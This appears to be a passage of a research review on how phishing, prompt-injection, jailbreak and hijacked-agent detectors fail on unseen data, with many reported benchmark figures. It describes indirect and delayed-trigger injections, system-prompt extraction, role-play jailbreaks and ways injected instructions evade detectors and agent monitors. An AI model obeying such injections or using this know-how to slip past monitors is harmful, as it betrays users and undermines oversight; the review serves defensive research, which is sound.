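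The most obvious change is in the language. A language model might rewrite a person's "URGENT!! You're mailbox is full, confirm you're password in 24 hour" as "Hello Maria, your mailbox is almost full. Please confirm your password today to keep receiving mail." The new version removes the errors and all-caps, sounds like an office notice, and greets the recipient by name. A model can also easily write many differently worded versions and add personal details from public profiles or invent plausible ones. In the studies that Chen and colleagues surveyed, machine-written phishing had more verbs and pronouns but fewer numbers than human-written phishing, and its sentence lengths and vocabulary were closer to those of business email.

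The attacker's goal limits how much a phishing message can change. The message still has to get someone to hand over a password, pay a bill or open a file, so it normally keeps the request, a link or other way to comply, and a reason to act soon.

Detectors should miss machine-written phishing if they mostly pick up bad grammar and stock phrases, but should still catch it if they represent what a message asks for, as pretraining is supposed to help them do. An early result by Nahmias and colleagues supports the second prediction. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) reports that they asked language models questions about the persuasion tactics in each email and trained a classifier on the answers. The training data contained only conventional phishing and legitimate mail, but the classifier reached an F1 of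 0.91 in a test with 333 machine-written, personalised phishing emails.

### Ten ready-made detectors

Chen and colleagues tested five academic and five industrial detectors on human-written and machine-written messages, without retraining any of them. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of phishing messages the detector catches and misses. TN and FP are the numbers of legitimate messages it passes and flags. An MCC of 1 means perfect classification, and 0 means no better than chance.

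Nine of the ten detectors had a lower MCC on machine-written messages than on human-written ones. SecureNet, which builds on the pretrained model DeBERTa, did best on human-written messages, but its MCC fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on machine-written ones. Only Phishing Email Agent improved, from 0.22 to 0.27, and it was weak on both.

A lower MCC can result from more missed phishing or more false positives, and the score alone does not distinguish between them. With equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has an MCC of 0.80. The MCC falls to 0.52 if recall drops to 60%, or if recall stays at 90% but the false-positive rate rises to 40%. Either kind of error could have increased here, because the machine-written messages included both phishing and legitimate ones.

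The researchers also sorted ways of producing phishing into nine stages, according to what the attacker controls. The stages range from asking a model directly, through rewriting existing messages and using automated workflows, to retraining the model. The benchmark covers six of the nine. The table shows the MCC of five detectors on some of the rewritten messages and on messages that different models wrote in the same automated workflow.

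| Machine-written messages | SecureNet | ScamLLM | PhishingV3 | SpamAssassin | T5-Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten, mainly with synonyms | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Rewritten more freely | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.42 | −0.11 |
| Written by GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Written by Claude | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Written by DeepSeek | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.22 | −0.09 |
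| Written by Llama | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.10 | −0.13 |

No detector did well on every set. T5-Phishing did worse than chance on four of these six sets, although its developers had reported 98.96% success in identifying machine-written phishing, according to Eskandarian and colleagues. High accuracy on one collection of generated emails is evidently a poor predictor of accuracy on another.

Two of the comparisons are better controlled than the overall result. In the first, Chen and colleagues varied only the procedure for rewriting the same 1,600 phishing messages, and the detectors' results still differed significantly. Free rewriting hurt SecureNet and ScamLLM far more than synonym substitution did, whereas SpamAssassin had a higher MCC on the freely rewritten set.

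The second comparison kept the prompts and workflow the same and changed only the model that wrote the phishing. SecureNet caught 7.4% of DeepSeek's phishing, while XGBoost, a detector based on writing style, caught 87.8%. XGBoost's MCC was only 0.20, so it probably flagged a great deal of legitimate mail too, which weakens this result as evidence against the prediction about meaning. Changing the model changed the attacks as well as the writing style. Messages from GPT-5.4 told the recipient to go to a web page 37% of the time, compared with 84% for Gemini.

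### When only the phishing changes

Hakim and colleagues ran a narrower test within DataPhish, using its original emails and machine rewrites of them. They trained detectors and set thresholds on human-written emails, then tested the detectors on machine-written phishing. No test email was a version of a training email, and the legitimate mail came from the same distribution in training and testing. A control test used human-written phishing, also unrelated to the training emails. The table gives recall with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate.

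| Method | Human-written phishing | Machine-written phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, logistic regression | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| Embeddings, logistic regression | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| Embeddings, nearest neighbours | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| CyberCane | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| Word counts, similarity to known phishing | 44.0% | 27.2% |

Rewriting did not reduce the recall of any method that used embeddings or learned from both classes. The small gains in the table are probably noise.

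Logistic regression on word counts also held up, which is more surprising because it has no pretraining and represents no meaning beyond individual words. The method in the last row uses the same word counts, but its recall fell by 17 points. An invented example suggests why. "Verify your account to avoid suspension" might become "Please confirm your account details so that your access continues". Leaving out common words, the two messages share only "account", and their cosine similarity is about 0.22. A method that looks for a close match among known phishing emails would therefore find little. Logistic regression does not need a close match. It may have learned from other phishing emails that "confirm", "account" and "access" are warning signs, and a rewrite that keeps the topic tends to keep such words.

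The first prediction was too simple because word counts reflect a message's topic as well as its errors, and the rewriting did not change the topic. Only the method that compared each email with stored phishing emails needed embeddings.

The experiment covers a mild change in the data. Hakim and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites paraphrase human originals and so contain the same scams. An attacker could produce something less familiar by asking a model for a new pretext or for a message about the recipient's current project.

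### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of detectors. Hakim and colleagues trained theirs on human-written emails from the same collection as the test emails. Chen and colleagues used finished products whose training data came from elsewhere. They also compared human-written and machine-written messages from different datasets, so, as they note, their overall result does not separate the effects of machine authorship and changing datasets. Their benchmark also lacked some of the signals that a filter would have in a working mail system, which could put products like SpamAssassin at a disadvantage.

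The same rewrites can affect two detectors differently. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) used a language model to write six variants of each of 3,300 phishing, spam and legitimate emails. They prompted two general-purpose models to sort the emails into these three classes. Qwen-2.5-72B was less accurate on the variants than on the originals, while Gemini-3.1-Pro was up to 2 points more accurate. Most of the errors were spam emails that the models labelled legitimate, so overall accuracy is weak evidence of how well they detect phishing.

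#### Rewrites that weaken the warning signs

In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to make phishing emails harder to detect by putting less pressure on the reader while keeping the original request. On emails from the Nazario collection, the accuracy of Gmail's filter fell from 96.8% to 88.0%, and that of logistic regression on word counts fell from 93.6% to 84.5%. Half of the test emails were legitimate and were not rewritten, so Gmail's 9-point drop means it missed about 18 more of every 100 phishing emails.

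In a similar test of general-purpose models, accuracy also fell, from 98.3% to 93.0% for GPT-4o and from 96.8% to 82.6% for Gemini 1.5. Even a model that represents meaning well can mistake a calm phishing request to update an account for a genuine notice, because the two read much alike.

The freely rewritten messages in Chen and colleagues' benchmark may have had a similar problem. Among those messages, requests about a login or account were 36 to 38 percentage points less common in the phishing that SecureNet and PhishingV3 missed than in the phishing they caught. Chen and colleagues treat the rewrites as having kept their phishing objective. But if the request in a message is no longer explicit, even a careful person might need more than the text to recognise it as phishing.

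#### Familiar originals

If the training data includes the original of a rewritten test email, rewriting can seem not to make detection harder. Hakim and colleagues excluded such originals, so this leakage does not explain their result.

Leakage can also make rewriting seem more harmful to detection than it is. The Nazario emails are old and public, so the developers of commercial filters may well have used them. Afane and colleagues trained their own classifiers on other emails from the same collections, which could include messages from the same campaigns. A detector could then do unusually well on the originals by matching familiar text. Rewriting would remove the match, and accuracy would fall even if the detector had no trouble with machine-written text as such. A fair baseline would be unfamiliar phishing written by people, as in Hakim and colleagues' control test. Afane and colleagues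 had no such control, so some of the drop they measured may come from the loss of familiar text.

#### Legitimate mail that also changes

Eskandarian and colleagues trained models on real emails and tested them on generated ones, then did the reverse. The first three models in the table were not pretrained on general text. BiLSTM is an LSTM that processes an email in both directions, and multi-head attention lets it give extra weight to several parts of the email at once. Each column gives accuracy, with the training data before the arrow and the test data after it.

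| Model | Real → real | Real → generated | Generated → generated | Generated → real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 87.0% | 80.7% | 88.9% | 71.9% |
| BiLSTM | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.7% | 75.6% |
| BiLSTM with multi-head attention | 94.5% | 91.8% | 94.2% | 79.8% |
| T5 | 98.9% | 93.0% | 97.8% | 93.5% |
| DeBERTa | 99.3% | 88.9% | 97.8% | 93.3% |
| ModernBERT | 99.2% | 87.3% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen-1.5B | 99.3% | 92.8% | 97.5% | 94.2% |

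Every model did worse when tested on generated rather than real emails, and pretraining did not consistently reduce the drop. ModernBERT lost 12 points, while the BiLSTM with multi-head attention lost only 3 and was more accurate on the generated emails than both ModernBERT and DeBERTa.

Eskandarian and colleagues conclude that emails rewritten by language models are harder to classify. The simplest models, however, caught generated phishing more often than real phishing. The BiLSTM's recall rose from 89% on real phishing to 97% on generated phishing, but its precision fell from 90% to 68%, which implies that its false-positive rate rose from about 9% to 39%. The plain LSTM's implied false-positive rate rose from 11% to 33%.

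The legitimate emails are therefore a more likely cause than the phishing. Most of the real legitimate emails available to the researchers came from Enron and none of the real phishing did, the same confound as in some of the earlier tests. The generated collection had its own legitimate emails, and a model that relied on Enron's style would flag many of them as phishing. The published results for the larger pretrained models do not separate missed phishing from false alarms, so it is unclear whether those models failed in the same way.

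According to Toth and colleagues, E-PhishGEN, a 2025 study by Pajola and colleagues, found that conventional classifiers trained on older collections lost even more, up to 40 percentage points, when tested on generated emails. The same objection applies here, because both the phishing and the legitimate emails in the test set were synthetic.

#### Is this a distribution shift?

Machine-written phishing changes the distribution of phishing text, P(x | y = phishing), but this harms a detector only if it affects the features the detector uses. In Hakim and colleagues' experiment it mostly did not, because topic words and embeddings still helped identify phishing after paraphrasing. Better grammar alone is therefore a weak reason to expect a detector to fail. There is more reason to expect failure when the language model uses new pretexts, hides the request or removes the pressure on the reader,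 because these change the features that signal phishing.

Legitimate senders also use language models, so the legitimate class changes too. Chen and colleagues scored messages for combinations of persuasion tactics, such as appeals to authority or friendliness. In human-written text, phishing scored higher than legitimate mail on every combination they reported. In machine-written text, phishing scored clearly higher on only two of 21 combinations, and both differences were small. Scores rose in phishing, but for most combinations they rose more in legitimate messages. For friendly appeals, the median rose by 0.70 in phishing and by 0.81 in legitimate messages.

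A detector that treats friendly persuasion as a warning sign would therefore raise more false alarms as ordinary staff start using language models, even if the phishing stayed the same. Among the shifts described earlier, this is a change in P(y | x) for this feature, because a warm, polished tone is no longer as strong a sign of phishing.

### Training on generated phishing

Generated emails are attractive as training data because real ones are scarce and private. But a classifier trained only on generated phishing can miss real phishing. In Eskandarian and colleagues' experiment, the LSTM trained on generated emails caught 90% of generated phishing but only 45% of real phishing. The BiLSTM caught 51% of real phishing, and 63% with multi-head attention. Precision stayed at about 88% to 92%, so the main problem here was missed phishing rather than false alarms.

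Generated collections may be too narrow. Gutierrez and colleagues obtained about 1,660 phishing emails from each of three language models, using prompts that combined a sender, a pretext and a requested action. There were only 320 combinations, so each model wrote about five emails per combination on average. All the emails fell into five themes, including parcel delivery and tax. Real collections also contain inheritance scams, broken formatting and messages that barely make sense. A classifier trained only on the generated emails would have no examples of these.

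Pretraining helped much more in this direction. The four pretrained models in the table lost only 3 to 5 points when they moved from generated to real emails, while the three models without pretraining lost 14 to 17. A fifth pretrained model, Phi-4 mini, lost almost 8. Pretraining text includes a lot of untidy human writing, which could make up for some of what the generated emails lack. The pretrained models are also much larger than the LSTMs, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

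Eskandarian and colleagues also trained a smaller model, a BiLSTM, to copy the outputs of a pretrained MobileBERT. After training on generated emails, the BiLSTM caught 98% of real phishing emails. However, its precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 17% on real legitimate mail, compared with about 4% on generated legitimate mail. This tests transfer fairly only if MobileBERT had not been trained on real phishing emails either.

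Afane and colleagues added rewritten phishing emails to the training data for three word-count classifiers, which raised their accuracy on rewritten phishing by 10 to 13 percentage points. The best of them reached 94.4%. But the test set contained only phishing, so the result does not measure how many more legitimate emails the retrained classifiers would block.

False alarms are a particular risk if the only machine-written messages in the training data are phishing, because a classifier could learn to treat the style of a language model as a sign of malice. It would do well in a test built the same way, but it would block legitimate email from employees who use a writing assistant. Detecting machine authorship is a poor substitute for detecting phishing when both classes contain machine-written text.

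Generating both classes in the same way makes this shortcut less useful. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) presents synthetic workplace emails in matched pairs. The emails in each pair have a similar scenario, tone and subject but differ in their phishing cues, much like the pairs that Ismail and colleagues added to their training data. A classifier trained on these pairs could still rely on cues that the designers chose but real attackers do not use, so it still needs to be tested on real emails.

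Detectors' results varied so much between generators in Chen and colleagues' benchmark that it also makes sense to use several generators and hold one out for testing. The original emails need checking before anyone rewrites them, because each rewrite inherits the label of its original. Toth and colleagues found that one of their phishing emails, taken from Nazario, was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They had already generated six variants of it, so seven emails were mislabelled.

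## Prompt-injection and jailbreak detectors tested on unseen datasets

A prompt injection is meant to make a language model follow a harmful instruction, much as a phishing email is meant to make a person follow one. A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stretch of text, so it may treat a sentence inside an email as a command. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the user's own prompt contains an instruction that conflicts with the developer's, from indirect injection, where a third party hides the instruction in a web page, an email or the output of a software tool.

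Jailbreaks try to make the model ignore its safety rules, for example by asking it to play a character who has none. Some attackers instead try to obtain the system prompt, which contains the developer's hidden instructions. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* that an attack can achieve one of these aims without the others. Many datasets mix attacks with different aims, so the label "malicious" covers many different things, as "phishing" did in the merged email collections.

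Two kinds of detector are common. The first is a fine-tuned text classifier, such as Meta's Prompt Guard 2 or ProtectAI's detector, both built on versions of DeBERTa. The second is a linear probe on a language model's internal activations. Probes avoid the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described. If the pretrained features were enough for generalisation, probes should do well on new datasets.

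Both kinds can raise false alarms on harmless instructions. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a grammar tool returns the advice "use active voice for clarity" to a writing assistant. A detector that looks for any instruction would flag this advice, even though it serves the user's task.

### Holding out 17 datasets in turn

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 public datasets totalling about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include jailbreaks, plain requests for harmful information, attempts to extract a password, and injections in emails and tool outputs. The harmless prompts include everyday questions and Enron emails. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, then trained probes on four language models, holding out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn. The table gives AUROC.

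| Model | Cross-validation | LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The four models score almost the same in cross-validation, with the smallest Qwen model slightly ahead of Llama. The LODO figures may be slightly too high, because LODO accuracy was also used to choose which layer of each model to use.

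The LODO figures combine two problems: poor ranking within datasets and scores that shift between them. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so AUROC cannot be calculated for them individually. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets, although a different probe scored each one. If one probe gives all its prompts higher scores than another does, the pooled AUROC can fall even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. Part of the gap may therefore come from these shifts, which are mainly a threshold problem. On the six datasets with both classes, LODO AUROC for Llama ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so ranking also failed in some cases. The best threshold for a single dataset varied from 0.01 to 0.73.

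Six datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The first column gives the accuracy of a probe trained on other prompts from the same dataset. The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

| Dataset | Contents | Familiar dataset | Held-out dataset | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
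| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and injections, harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Injections, harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

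The probe's false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when Enron was left out of its training data. A likely reason is that most of the other emails in the training data came from two collections of injection attacks, so without Enron, an email format would have been a good sign of an attack.

Results on one dataset can also depend heavily on the language model. When InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in the output of software tools, was held out, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Probes on the larger Llama-3.3-70B caught only 29% or 65%, depending on the layer. InjecAgent has no harmless prompts, so it is unclear from these figures whether the Qwen probe ranked the attacks badly or only scored them all below 0.5.

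Fomin also held out whole categories of prompt. For harmful requests, recall fell from 71.1% when one dataset was held out to 44.6% when both harmful-request datasets were. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, recall fell by only about 1 percentage point. The two harmful-request datasets are very similar, so when LODO held out only one of them, the test contained little that was new.

### Measuring reliance on one dataset

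To find out what the classifiers relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as role-play or garbled characters. Fomin trained logistic regression on these features and measured how much each weight changed when a dataset was missing from training:

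r = min over i of (w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w)

Here w is the feature's weight after training on all the datasets, w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i, and r is its retention. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data, 1.9 without Enron, 2.1 without Qualifire and 0.3 without Mosscap. The ratios are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.15, so its retention is 0.15, and most of its weight depended on Mosscap. If the weight had changed sign without Mosscap, retention would have been negative.

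Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that standard, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, it would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with one of 0.7.

A feature with low retention can still be related to malice. Nearly all the password-extraction attacks are in Mosscap, so a feature that recognises requests for a password would lose most of its support without Mosscap. Mosscap accounted for more of the shortcuts than any other dataset, and some of those shortcuts may be real signs of attack that only one dataset covered.

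A separate classifier identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. This does not show that the detectors rely on the source, and the same limitation applies to Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan's similar result for email collections.

In the most direct test, Fomin removed all 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier, and its average LODO AUROC on datasets with both classes surprisingly fell only from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features evidently carried much the same information, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The analysis also concerns classifiers built on autoencoder features, which performed well below the ordinary probe on Llama (LODO AUROC of 0.838 versus 0.912).

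### Seven remedies

Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on its training sources, six on Llama and one on Gemma. Their effects on the overall LODO result ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

- Adversarial training, which penalises a representation if a second classifier can identify the dataset from it, gained 0.4 points and was unstable from run to run.
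- Giving more weight to prompts from small datasets lost 1.0 point, and a milder version lost 0.5.
- Balancing the categories of attack lost 0.8 points.
- Balancing malicious and harmless prompts made almost no difference.
- Setting the shortcut features to zero on Gemma gained 0.7 points.
- Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lost 1.75 points.

The last remedy removes the directions that identify a dataset. Removing 16 random directions instead changed the result by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify a dataset must also contain information about malice. Removing them raised accuracy on one held-out set of email injections by 21 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.

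Such an overlap is almost unavoidable with this collection, because in the 11 datasets with a single class, the dataset determines the label. A method that makes these datasets indistinguishable must also discard some of what separates malicious from harmless prompts, much as in the earlier counterexample about matching features across domains. Adding harmless prompts in the style of each attack dataset would address the cause more directly, but it might not close the gap. Accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points across five datasets that already contained a good mix of both classes.

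### Ready-made detectors on the same data

Fomin also ran ready-made detectors on the combined collection. The Deepset detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa, caught nearly every attack but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. ProtectAI's detector flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught just 8% of indirect injections. It also caught none of the plain harmful requests, though a prompt-injection detector shouldn't be expected to flag those.

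At a false-positive rate of 3.0%, the probe on Llama caught 60.4% of indirect injections, while LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 27.4%. At Prompt Guard 2's much lower false-positive rate of 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5% of indirect injections and 20.4% of jailbreaks, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% and 48.5%. These figures contradict the claim in Fomin's summary that the probe catches more indirect injections than Prompt Guard 2 at equal false-positive rates.

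Neither the probe nor the ready-made detectors had a clear advantage in the comparison. Fomin set the probe's thresholds using harmless prompts from the test data, which an operator could not do, but the detectors' developers may have trained them on some of these public datasets.

### Attacks that get very low scores

An application may treat a detector's score as the probability that an input is an attack, as well as comparing it with a threshold. A detector is well calibrated if about 10% of the inputs that score 0.1 are attacks, about 50% of those that score 0.5 are, and so on. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) studied how well detectors stay calibrated and their thresholds keep working when the attacks change.

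Biswas tested ProtectAI's detector, two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, and Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a detector. Biswas set each detector's threshold to allow a 1% false-positive rate on 399 harmless prompts from the Deepset collection, then applied it unchanged to other data. Some of the indirect injections in that data inserted scams or misinformation into documents. Others, which Biswas calls hijacks, were instructions for the model to change its behaviour in ways that look innocent, such as answering in another language or in emoji. Each cell gives the share of attacks missed, followed by the false-positive rate.

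| Detector | Direct injection | Indirect, harmful content | Indirect, hijack | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 55% / 1.0% | 65% / 39.7% | 69% / 39.7% | 14% / 1.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 53% / 1.0% | 22% / 14.5% | 69% / 14.5% | 1% / 16.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 84% / 1.0% | 90% / 2.7% | 97% / 2.7% | 8% / 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 31% / 1.0% | 47% / 0.1% | 81% / 0.1% | 8% / 8.8% |

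The detectors' thresholds transferred badly to the new documents, causing both false alarms and missed attacks. ProtectAI's detector flagged 40% of harmless documents and still missed most injections. Its AUROC was below 0.45 on both kinds of indirect injection, so no threshold would have made it useful. Qwen's AUROC on hijacks was 0.91, but its threshold was far too strict. It flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents and missed 81% of the attacks.

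Biswas's main finding is that the detectors score the attacks they miss as almost certainly benign, but the thresholds largely guarantee this. Severity, the average of 1 − p over missed attacks, where p is the detector's score, was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every case with enough misses to calculate it. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had a threshold of 0.004, so every attack it missed scored below that and severity had to exceed 0.996. The thresholds for the other two fine-tuned detectors, 0.028 and 0.021, likewise force severity above 0.97. Severity would be this high even if a detector missed very few attacks.

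The scores of all the attacks, caught or missed, are better evidence. On indirect injections with harmful content, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a low average calibration error, 0.06, mainly because 778 of the 838 documents were harmless. For the 60 attacks alone, the average distance between the score and the correct answer of 1 was 0.91. A program that gave every document a score of 0 would detect nothing, yet its calibration error would be 60/838, or 0.07.

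The attack-only figure also has a weakness, because it doesn't separate poor calibration from poor ability to tell the classes apart. Even a well-calibrated detector must give low scores to attacks that look just like harmless documents. Still, the same Prompt Guard model caught 78% of these attacks at its threshold of 0.004. Its scores were useful for ranking but badly misleading as probabilities. An application that trusted every input scoring below 0.5 would have let most of the attacks through.

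A controlled experiment suggests why indirect injections are hard to detect. ProtectAI's detector gave innocent-looking instructions an average score of 0.52 when they stood alone, but 0.07 inside a document. The added length did not explain the drop, because the score was 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text around the instructions and 0.60 with the same amount of meaningless padding. Prompt Guard 2 scored these instructions near zero in every setting and responded more to harmful wording. Both detectors had evidently learned what attacks tend to look like, and their scores depended little on whether a document contained instructions aimed at the model.

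### The best detector depends on the test

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared pretrained classifiers with simpler ones. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa, trained logistic regression on word counts and on pretrained embeddings, and added hand-written rules for signs of attack. The rules give points for phrases that tell a model to ignore earlier instructions, imitate a system message or request encoded output.

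All the classifiers were trained on the same three public datasets and tested on three sets not used in training. The first combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The second combined injections with NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". The third was Qualifire, which contains both classes.

The fine-tuned models did best on familiar data and on the first test set. Results on the first test set may overstate the benefit of pretraining, because all its harmful prompts came from one source and all its harmless ones from another. The second test set is more demanding, since a classifier has to distinguish an attack from a harmless prompt with similar vocabulary. Classifiers using word counts were unexpectedly competitive on it. Adding the rules to RoBERTa improved results slightly in some settings.

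The form of the input can also change which detector is best. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied injections that take effect only when triggered, such as an instruction to forward all emails when the user says "thanks". On separate documents, Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.95, while PIShield, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, had 0.74.

The researchers then applied both detectors to the tool outputs of an AI agent, with false-positive rates of at most 1%. Without a detector, 34.3% of the attacks succeeded. Prompt Guard 2 reduced this to 22.7% and PIShield to 9.7%, so PIShield gave better protection even though it had looked much worse on documents. The tool outputs were longer and mostly structured data, which may have affected the two detectors differently.

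### Detectors of hijacked agents

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email program or a web browser. Even if a detector misses an injection, the agent's later actions may show that it is pursuing someone else's goal. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested whether detectors of this behaviour work on a new benchmark. Six of the eleven earlier evaluations they reviewed had no test on a second benchmark or source.

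They trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions, and tested them on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of five commercial models. As a control, they trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on different user tasks from the same dataset. A sixth detector, Meta's AlignmentCheck, needed no training because it prompts a general-purpose model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. The table gives AUROC.

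| Detector | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as the number of tool calls | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tool names | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Pretrained embeddings of each step | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word counts over the full text | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

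AlignmentCheck, running on Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.856 on AgentDrift and 0.930 on AgentDojo.

None of the trained detectors did better than chance on the new benchmark, AgentDojo, including the one that used pretrained embeddings. The control results rule out AgentDojo's difficulty as the explanation. Both benchmarks contained easy shortcuts. On AgentDrift, the token "2026" occurred in 74% of harmless training sessions and 5% of hijacked ones. On AgentDojo, five fixed phrases occurred in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and no harmless ones. A rule based on those phrases had an AUROC of 0.998.

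Pretraining did help with one narrower shift. When Abbasi and colleagues held out one of AgentDrift's five domains, such as banking or email, all the tools in that domain were new to the detectors. The detector based on tool sequences fell to between 0.64 and 0.74, while the one using pretrained embeddings stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. Pretrained embeddings capture some of the meaning of a new tool name, which the sequence detector can only process as an unknown symbol.

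Much of the sequence detector's problem arose because no training session had contained the symbol for an unknown tool. In a related test, the researchers hid every tool name, and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.67. Replacing a fifth of the tool names with that symbol during training raised the AUROC with hidden names to 0.79. Word counts did even better than pretrained embeddings on held-out domains, at 0.98 or more, probably because the same generator had written the sessions in every domain. That advantage disappeared on AgentDojo.

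AlignmentCheck transferred much better. It receives the user's request and the agent's actions but none of the tool output, so the fixed attack phrases could not help it directly. However, Meta had previously evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo and may have adjusted it to suit that benchmark. The two benchmarks also differ in how they define a hijack and construct attacks, among other things, so this comparison is not enough to determine which difference made the trained detectors fail.

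Again, a monitor that ranked sessions well did not necessarily produce useful alerts. With its standard decision rule, AlignmentCheck running on Llama flagged 90.0% of hijacked and 17.3% of harmless AgentDojo sessions. If 20 of 1,000 sessions were hijacked, it would catch 18 and raise about 170 false alarms, a precision of 9.6%. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck had a false-positive rate of only 3.8% on AgentDojo, which would give a precision of 32% at the same attack rate. On AgentDrift, the same monitor flagged 31.3% of sessions without a successful attack, which would lower its precision to about 5%.

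### Near-perfect results on unseen attacks and documents

Some detectors have done extremely well on data they were not trained on. Nayan and colleagues built AdvGuard to detect attempts to extract a system prompt over many messages. It uses embeddings to link each message to the most similar earlier one, then classifies the pattern of links with a neural network. An attacker who keeps rephrasing one request produces a large cluster of similar messages.

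The researchers trained AdvGuard on three of four attack families and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each family. Average recall was 99.98%, with no false alarms.

This is good evidence that AdvGuard can recognise a new attack tool that works in a similar way. All four families produce many related queries, so the pattern stays similar even when the wording changes. But the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same pool, so the test did not include a change in harmless inputs, which caused most of the problems for phishing classifiers. In other experiments, where AdvGuard monitored different kinds of harmless traffic, its false-positive rate reached 3.4%.

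AdvGuard runs its full analysis only once a cluster contains 30 messages. Until then, it relies on a fine-tuned DeBERTa that checks each message separately. In tests on long conversations, this model alone caught 69% of attacks.

Szczepaniak and colleagues tested the opposite change, keeping the attacks similar and varying the harmless text. Their detector, DeFuse, divides a document into overlapping windows of 15 words, scores each one and uses the highest score. They trained it on Enron emails and on generated attacks with delayed triggers. They set its threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on the Enron emails, then applied that threshold to four new sources.

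| Source | False positives, 100-word extracts | Typical full length | False positives, full documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (familiar) | 3.6% | 200 words | 5.8% |
| Hillary Clinton's emails | 6.3% | 200 words | 9.3% |
| C4 (web pages) | 6.3% | 212 words | 17.7% |
| Wikipedia | 8.5% | 979 words | 46.0% |
| Government reports | 5.5% | 6,690 words | 83.9% |

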